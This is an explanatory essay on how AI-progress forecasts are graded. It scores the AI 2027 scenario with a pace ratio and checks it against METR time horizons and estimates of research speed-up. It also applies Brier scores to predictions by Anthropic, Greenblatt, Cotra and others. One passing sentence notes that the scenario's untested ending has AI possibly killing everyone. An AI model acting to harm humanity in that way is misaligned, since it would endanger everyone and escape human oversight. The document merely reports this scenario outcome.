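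The model published with the AI 2027 scenario gives a time horizon of three working weeks, or 120 hours. The best public models are more than two doublings short of that, which is about eight months at METR's current doubling time. The gap is larger at an 80% success rate. However, OpenBrain's models in the scenario were internal, and real companies also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones.

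The last row needs a conversion because the scenario's 1.9 covers only research on methods. If methods supply half of all progress, a methods speed-up of 1.9 makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues judged AI's 1.7-fold speed-up of Anthropic's overall progress to be five months ahead of the scenario. In August they had considered this measure further behind schedule than any other quantity except public awareness of AI. Most of the change in their assessment came from replacing their own guesses with METR's evidence, though AI's contribution probably also grew over the autumn.

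### The pace ratio

To summarise results like these, Lifland and Kokotajlo use a pace ratio:

$$\text{pace ratio} = \frac{\text{progress observed}}{\text{progress predicted}}$$

A ratio of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5 points, so a simple calculation gives a ratio of 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19. This is an extreme case, since it covers only a few months and a benchmark on which scores were already close to the maximum.

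In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. The figure depends on how they average the predictions. Grouping them into categories gives 58% to 66%, whereas treating each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider a less direct sign of progress than what models can do. That is reasonable, but the choice of method can change the estimate by as much as 26 percentage points.

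One of the ratios is ambiguous because the group's original graph of time horizons contained an error and didn't match the model it was supposed to illustrate. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model.

Dividing a forecast's timeline by its pace ratio also gives revised dates. In the scenario, takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would start after 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and end after 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

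By August, the AI Futures Project had raised the ratio to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise reflects faster progress, but dropping the group's oldest predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, must have contributed too. The low ratio for AI's effect on research held the overall ratio down. METR's first trial had convinced the group that AI helped less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed, so the scenario's starting point was wrong as well as its growth. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) called the resulting grade arguably too harsh.

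Even 65% of the scenario's pace was faster than Lifland had expected. In the scenario, an AI model automates coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median forecast was 2030, roughly 63 months after publication, which implies about 40% of the scenario's pace.

### Gradings by outsiders

Johannes Haus, a consultant, divided the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and estimated that events moved at about 70% of the predicted pace until shortly before METR's report. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes his tracker and a check by MIT Technology Review, which found the scenario largely right about revenue, power use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, but much weaker on how society would respond. The critic Gary Marcus had called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". "Not a work of science" seems too harsh for a document with this many checkable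 numbers, although its ending, in which AI may kill everyone, remains untested.

Naam looks at work inside companies and gets a far less favourable result. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own tasks and 114 times as long as Google's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scenario's horizons refer to tidy test tasks like METR's. But it shows that AI could match the scenario's forecasts on tests and still be far less useful in practice than OpenBrain's agents.

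*AI 2027* also did well compared with other forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The result was 81%, but respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

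The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades eight predictions from an older essay of the same name, which forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, four as undecided, and one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong.

### Four revisions in a year

In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. The medians in the table are for the Automated Coder unless stated otherwise.

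| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Little change | Little change | Coding uplift, revenue and the higher pace ratio |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | The same | METR's report on Anthropic |

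In April, the AI Futures Project cited new time horizons from METR, including one for Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. The group also cited Claude Code, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which was more of a judgement. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half shift in his forecast. Lifland's forecast moved about as far without that change, so the new data probably caused most of the shift.

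November's shift was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and everyone else in the group had expected slower progress. Less than three months later, they all expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

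#### Could the forecast fail?

Forecasters should use new evidence when it arrives, so frequent revisions are not a fault in themselves. The group named its evidence each time and revised in both directions. It also recorded in advance what it would track in 2026, including time horizons, revenue and surveys of uplift. Its model failed a test, because it had given a very low probability to the speed-up that METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues openly acknowledged that the model had been wrong and that they weren't yet sure why.

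The pace ratio is easier to criticise because it counts any shortfall only as a delay. A ratio of 0.3 would still have meant the same scenario, spread over more years. Lifland and Kokotajlo allow for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they haven't specified what would count as that. One possible sign is a wide spread between the ratios for different measures, because a single pace can't describe progress if revenue is ahead of the scenario and time horizons are behind it.

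Since August, the group has also based its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the prediction clearer, but if a government ordered a slowdown in 2027, the forecast could not be judged right or wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the group had been too sure of its earlier dates. In August, Lifland and Brendan Halstead both made their forecasts later than the model's output to allow for unknown errors in it. The next big surprise pointed towards earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were moving. His argument relies partly on hindsight. But a single, heavily redacted report shouldn't move a well-founded forecast by more than a year, so either the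 earlier forecast gave too little weight to what the companies said or the new one gives too much to METR.

A consistent forecaster can't expect their forecast to move in one direction on average. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a result that would bring a forecast date forward by 18 months. If the result doesn't appear, the date should move later by 18 × 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.75 months, or about three weeks. A sound forecaster therefore delays the date slightly after uneventful months, and whether the AI Futures Project does this in 2027 will be a fair test of its method.

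### Forecasts of the speed-up itself

Ryan Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. This was lower than the AI Futures Project's scenario. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the increase of 0.7 is between two and five times the 0.15 to 0.3 that Greenblatt expected.

METR's uncertainty makes it less clear that Greenblatt's forecast was too low. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.2. Assuming the same 80% share, METR's estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers gives a speed-up from AI of 1.3. Greenblatt's range could therefore still be right for the industry as a whole, even if it was too low for Anthropic.

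Progress in 2025 gave Greenblatt some reason for caution. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), written that August, described reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced a time horizon of 8 hours by then. GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, so progress was about 50% faster, but without the large jump that much greater use of reinforcement learning might have caused. A forecaster who took 2025 as a guide would naturally have expected something modest from 2026.

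### The case for a slower takeoff

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR, using an uplift of 7 for Anthropic's researchers. But by Tadepalli's formula for labour and experiment compute, a company whose staff work 7 times as fast could lose 91% of its experiment compute and still do as much research as before. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would give up that much compute in exchange for the speedup.

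OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The same formula converts this to an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. However, the question compares the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI, so the result leaves out everything GPT-5.2 already contributed. This makes it a good measure of recent gains at OpenAI but not of AI's total effect. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher.

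Experiment compute could explain some of the rest. If Anthropic had twice as much as its trend implied, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In that case, AI would still indirectly cause part of the growth in compute, but progress would slow again once the company could no longer give experiments a larger share of its chips.

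Another objection is that AI that outperforms every AI researcher might still be unable to run a hospital or negotiate a contract, because the data needed to learn such work comes slowly and from outside the AI company. METR's report contains no evidence about the step from automated AI research to these other kinds of work, so it gives people who already expected that step to take many years no reason to change their forecast.

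The researcher Ege Erdil's forecast is slow but still includes a lot of progress. In a November debate with Kokotajlo, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

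Impressive new abilities in 2027 would therefore not count against Erdil, whose view implies that such abilities will keep arriving through 2028 while people remain better than AI at some important work. Even the outcome at the end of 2028 would separate the two forecasters only moderately. Someone who now finds them equally credible, and takes Kokotajlo's chance as exactly 50%, would become 62% confident in Erdil if no such AI had appeared, because that outcome favours Erdil by 80 to 50. If it had appeared, they would become 71% confident in Kokotajlo.

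### What separates fast from slow models so far

Many of the most striking developments fit both fast and slow takeoff models. In a slow takeoff, AI can write most of a company's code, because other work can still limit the pace. Revenue can also grow tenfold in a year, since useful products don't have to be good at research. Time horizons that double every few months fit both kinds of model too, as long as the doubling time stays constant. *AI 2027*'s errors about China, security and public opinion concern how people respond to AI, so they don't favor either kind.

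METR's result does favour some of these forecasts over others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces more capable AI. For the second link, METR's result is evidence against only the most severe compute bottlenecks. Compute could still become the limit at a 3x or 5x speed-up, which Davidson always found more plausible. The result therefore gives people who expect a slow takeoff because of these milder bottlenecks little reason to change their forecast.

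Davidson adds that if AI supplied less labour than METR thinks, each unit of research must have produced more progress than expected, which also makes the loop stronger. This argument holds if other inputs grew as usual, but not if Tadepalli's explanation is right, because extra compute for experiments would mean that Anthropic put more into its research.

Two observations count somewhat against the models that predict the fastest takeoff. OpenAI's time horizon on its own work has grown slowly, although the record is only four months long. Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed, has also caught up. Its best public model was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's six months before Tadepalli wrote, but by November they were roughly even. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the company with the best internal models should be pulling away. Google may still be behind on unreleased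 models, which outsiders can't compare.

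## How predictions that name a date for powerful AI are judged

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Events can settle a disagreement like this only if people agree beforehand on what would count as a correct prediction. A dated prediction can be checked if it specifies a capability, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion (the observable condition that decides whether it came true).

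The resolution criterion is usually the hard part. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra counted AI R&D as fully automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. This criterion is exact, but no company will try it, so people who know the company would have to estimate the answer. A prediction by the journalist Kevin Roose, included in the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, is much easier to check. Roose expected one or more AI companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had created artificial general intelligence (AGI). Anyone can see whether a company has made such a claim, but the claim could be false.

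Even a benchmark score can change after a prediction has been graded. Epoch AI first reported the best 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. Disputes over wording are also common in prediction markets, and Alexander (2026) complains about this in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### Medians and the Brier score

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Someone whose median is 2030 thinks the event is as likely to happen after 2030 as by then, so if it still hasn't happened in 2031, that is only weak evidence against their forecast.

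Median times for successive steps also can't be added together like deadlines. Suppose each of a project's two steps has a 60% chance of taking 1 year and a 40% chance of taking 10 years. Each step has a median of 1 year, but the chance that both take 1 year is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median for the whole project is 11 years rather than 2. Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, show the same effect. There are about 3.5 years between the median date for AI that contributes more to AI R&D than all human researchers do and the median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. But if the earlier milestone comes before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years.

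A forecast with a probability can get a score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class by December 2027. OpenAI's agents solved one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, so Todd's forecast scores (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 90% would have scored 0.01.

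The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right. That term is zero when $p$ equals $q$, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. The other term is luck, and for a single forecast it can easily be larger than any difference in skill.

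Several forecasts together are more informative than one. Cotra listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do at the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After the Navier–Stokes proof, that forecast looks wrong, so giving AI a 20% chance of being able to do the task scores 0.64. If Cotra is right about the other four, each scores 0.04 and the average is 0.16, which is the expected score for a forecaster who is 80% sure each time and right 80% of the time.

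### Anthropic's prediction of March 2025

When Anthropic published its advice to the White House on a national AI plan in March 2025, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this view to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei had been even less definite in his essay, where he allowed that they might take much longer.

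That autumn, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt examined Anthropic's prediction. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. Greenblatt assumed about 50%, but nobody can calculate a Brier score for the prediction because Anthropic never gave a probability.

#### The four properties

Anthropic listed four properties that powerful AI would have. One is intellectual ability matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. As far as public evidence goes, AI has reached this level in mathematics but not in most disciplines, so this property is unmet. Besides the Navier–Stokes problem, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, according to Todd. But prizewinners are also good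 at finding new ideas, and leading models were weak at this on Epoch AI's research tasks.

Another property is the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work uses, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Anthropic set no standard of reliability for this ability. Models could already operate computers when Anthropic wrote this, and the best OSWorld score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during the period that Epoch AI graded. Models probably have this ability if the description is read literally. If it means using any program as dependably as an office worker does, a 2025 score on simple tasks isn't enough to show whether they have it.

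Powerful AI should also be able to reason on its own through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a very capable employee would. Greenblatt points out that Amodei's similar wording is ambiguous. It could mean tasks that take people weeks, or an AI that runs for weeks, which might do far more work. On METR's tasks, public models can complete work that takes people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. Greenblatt's agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two large software projects whose results agents could easily check. But at OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours, which is different from the AI asking for clarification. So AI can work this independently on some software tasks, but not on complex tasks in general.

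The last property is the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. A model that sends commands to one laboratory robot would fit that description, but running the laboratory would be a far greater achievement. Anthropic didn't specify which it meant, so this property can't be judged as written.

#### Greenblatt's version

Greenblatt replaced the list with three things that powerful AI should be able to automate:

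- Virtually all AI R&D, at a pace at least comparable to that of human researchers.
- Virtually all the remote work in scientific R&D at any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields.
- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to do perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

This is a demanding reading, but it is supported by Amodei's essay, which describes millions of copies of an AI, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed and with more skill than the most capable people. Greenblatt's version leaves out physical work, which avoids the vaguest of Anthropic's properties. By this test, the prediction will clearly have failed if AI obviously can't do any of these things at the start of July 2027.

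Of Greenblatt's three conditions, the automation of AI R&D should be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies, and it was unmet at last report. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which suggests that it had not yet happened. The other two conditions look unmet too, although the deadline is still seven months away. Nobody has tested AI on all the remote work of a whole company or across most white-collar jobs, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

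#### Milestones along the way

Waiting until July 2027 would give little warning if Anthropic turned out to be right, so Greenblatt worked out what should happen earlier by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027*. In autumn 2025, AI was at about the level the scenario had given for June, 27 months before powerful AI arrives in the scenario. Anthropic's date left 17 months, so the remaining steps would have to happen in about 60% of the time the scenario allowed.

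| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | Met, though perhaps late |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; tasks of two weeks | Speed probably met, task length unmet |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks of many months | Speed undecidable, task length unmet |
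| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Unmet on public evidence |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI R&D | Not yet due |

The tasks here are ordinary engineering jobs inside an AI company, which are harder for AI than METR's test tasks. Greenblatt adjusts for this by halving METR's time horizon. The 27-hour time horizon of the best public models in November would become 13.5 hours, which is more than a working day but far less than two weeks. Companies' unreleased models may do better.

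This is close to what Greenblatt predicted. Extrapolating METR's trend gave a 16-hour horizon for the end of 2026, and Greenblatt expected December of that year to look like the March milestone.

Greenblatt expected engineers to be 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year and gave only about a 15% chance to a speed-up of more than 10 times. Cotra's November estimate of the speed-up for Anthropic's researchers is about 10 times, and the researchers' own informal estimate is 12. If those estimates are right, task length has followed the path Greenblatt expected while speed has risen faster than on Anthropic's path, although the milestones assumed that the two would rise together. This may be because researchers get much more out of AI by splitting up work and correcting the results than its performance on whole tasks suggests. But both estimates are very uncertain.

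Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and would have raised it only to about 15% if both halves of the June milestone had come true on time. The 6% forecast will get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then and 0.88 if it does. The 50% forecast that Greenblatt attributes to Anthropic will get 0.25 either way. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, that wouldn't show that Anthropic's view of AI was badly wrong, since events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. Greenblatt mainly asks Anthropic to admit it if the prediction fails.

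### Goals, forecasts and early revisions

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction". But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described the dates as internal goals that might be quite wrong. The difference between a goal and a prediction matters for scoring, because a company can sensibly set a goal it has only a 30% chance of reaching.

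OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. The frequent interventions by staff don't contradict this, since OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction. However, OpenAI didn't say what success rate it required, so outsiders can tell only that the goal was met on OpenAI's terms. The 2028 goal will have the same problem unless OpenAI publishes a test for it beforehand.

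Cotra's January predictions are much easier to grade. They all resolve on 31 December 2026, and the numerical ones come with a median and a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile:

| Quantity | Median | Range | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | $100 billion by July, without xAI |

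By early March, Cotra had decided that the January forecast for time horizons was much too low. METR had just estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. So far the January forecast looks better than the revision. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR changed its tasks in November and Cotra had doubted that it could measure such long horizons at all. Still, the episode illustrates the risk of revising a forecast because of one noisy measurement, even when the forecaster has pointed out the noise, as Cotra did.

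Cotra kept the probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2026 at 10%, though other forecasters had thought this a bit high. If that doesn't happen by then, the forecast will score 0.01, barely worse than the 0.0025 for a forecast of 5%.

Greenblatt also revised forecasts in spring 2026, after watching agents complete very large software projects. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. The ratio now seemed to be around 20, and possibly well over 100. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time on tasks of this kind that take people years or even decades. Greenblatt also raised the probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

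The software forecast probably can't be settled, because there is no agreed set of such tasks and nobody can time people on a task that takes a decade. As a rough check, METR's November figure of 27 hours times a ratio of 20 is 540 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Even one working year of 2,000 hours would require a ratio of about 74. The forecast could still be right, but only if the ratio has grown or was at the high end of Greenblatt's guesses.

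Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have also given dates. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, so between late 2028 and late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg provisionally put the probability of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a lower standard than matching the best that any human mind has done. Their forecasts may therefore differ only because they define AGI differently.

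Legg gave a probability, so his forecast will score 0.12 if it comes true and 0.42 if it doesn't, provided people can agree on what is typical. Hassabis gave no probability but has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Success would be spectacular, but the test would cover one extraordinary ability and not the full range.

### What past errors reveal about powerful AI

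Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in 6 months took 6 to 18 months.

Most forecasters on one panel expected models to reach a time horizon of 3 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

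A claim by Amodei fits Todd's rule fairly well. In March 2025, he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt says that didn't happen on time, but by May 2026, 14 months after the claim, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Anthropic predicted powerful AI roughly 22 months ahead, and stretching that period by the same factor of 1 to 3 gives a range from the end of 2026 to late 2030.

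The rule probably does not extend that far. Many of the forecasts Todd scored depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so forecasters who expected a return to the older trend were wrong about nearly everything. A dozen such misses are closer to one mistake than to twelve independent ones, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias among forecasters than the count suggests.

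The errors also went in both directions. In the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but respondents underestimated a hacking benchmark by 20 points. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. Cotra predicted that revenue would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and the result was $30.5 billion. Part of that error may be due to the starting figure. If it was really $6.4 billion, as one of Cotra's friends found, the same growth rate would have given about $24 billion.

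More importantly, benchmarks and revenue measure only part of what powerful AI requires, since benchmarks mostly test work that a program can check and AI can earn revenue without replacing anyone. Forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and such effects are closer to what would follow if Greenblatt's conditions on remote work were met. The mathematics result is the best evidence for applying Todd's lesson to powerful AI, because solving famous open problems was thought to require originality that benchmarks miss. The result justifies moving dates for powerful AI somewhat earlier, but not assuming that the people who were most optimistic about benchmarks are right about AI in hospitals and laboratories.

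### Definitions, interests and side effects

Forecasters can change a prediction's meaning without changing its date. Cotra's definition of full automation allows progress to slow by 25% without human staff, while Greenblatt's allows about 5%. Greenblatt now also forecasts a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt notes the difference, which changes the probability by the end of 2028 by about 4 percentage points (30% against 26%). A company that wanted to declare success could later choose among such reasonable-sounding definitions.

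Companies have reasons to predict that powerful AI will arrive soon. Anthropic made its prediction in a document that asked for tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI. Predicting an early date makes such requests more urgent and appeals to investors. But insiders see models first, and in Todd's comparison, company leaders did better than superforecasters who had no stake in the result. The companies' interest doesn't justify ignoring their forecasts, but it is a good reason to insist on a resolution criterion and an outside judge.

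Predictions can also affect what they predict. Pachocki said that OpenAI plans its work around its target dates, so the dates direct staff and chips towards the goal. Forecasts of danger can instead slow the work down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors, and that companies must therefore slow down. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, Anthropic could say that it would have arrived on time without the slowdown.

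Forecasters can guard against this by making the prediction conditional on no deliberate slowdown, as the AI Futures Project does, but then the forecast can't be scored if a slowdown happens. Greenblatt's spring forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action, which Greenblatt concedes may be a mistake. AI forecasters may also be of limited help here. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear how well they handle conditional ones.

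A company could at least record how long each delay lasted and which work it stopped. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, while some other research continued. A pause that short could explain why a model arrived a few weeks late, but not a year late.
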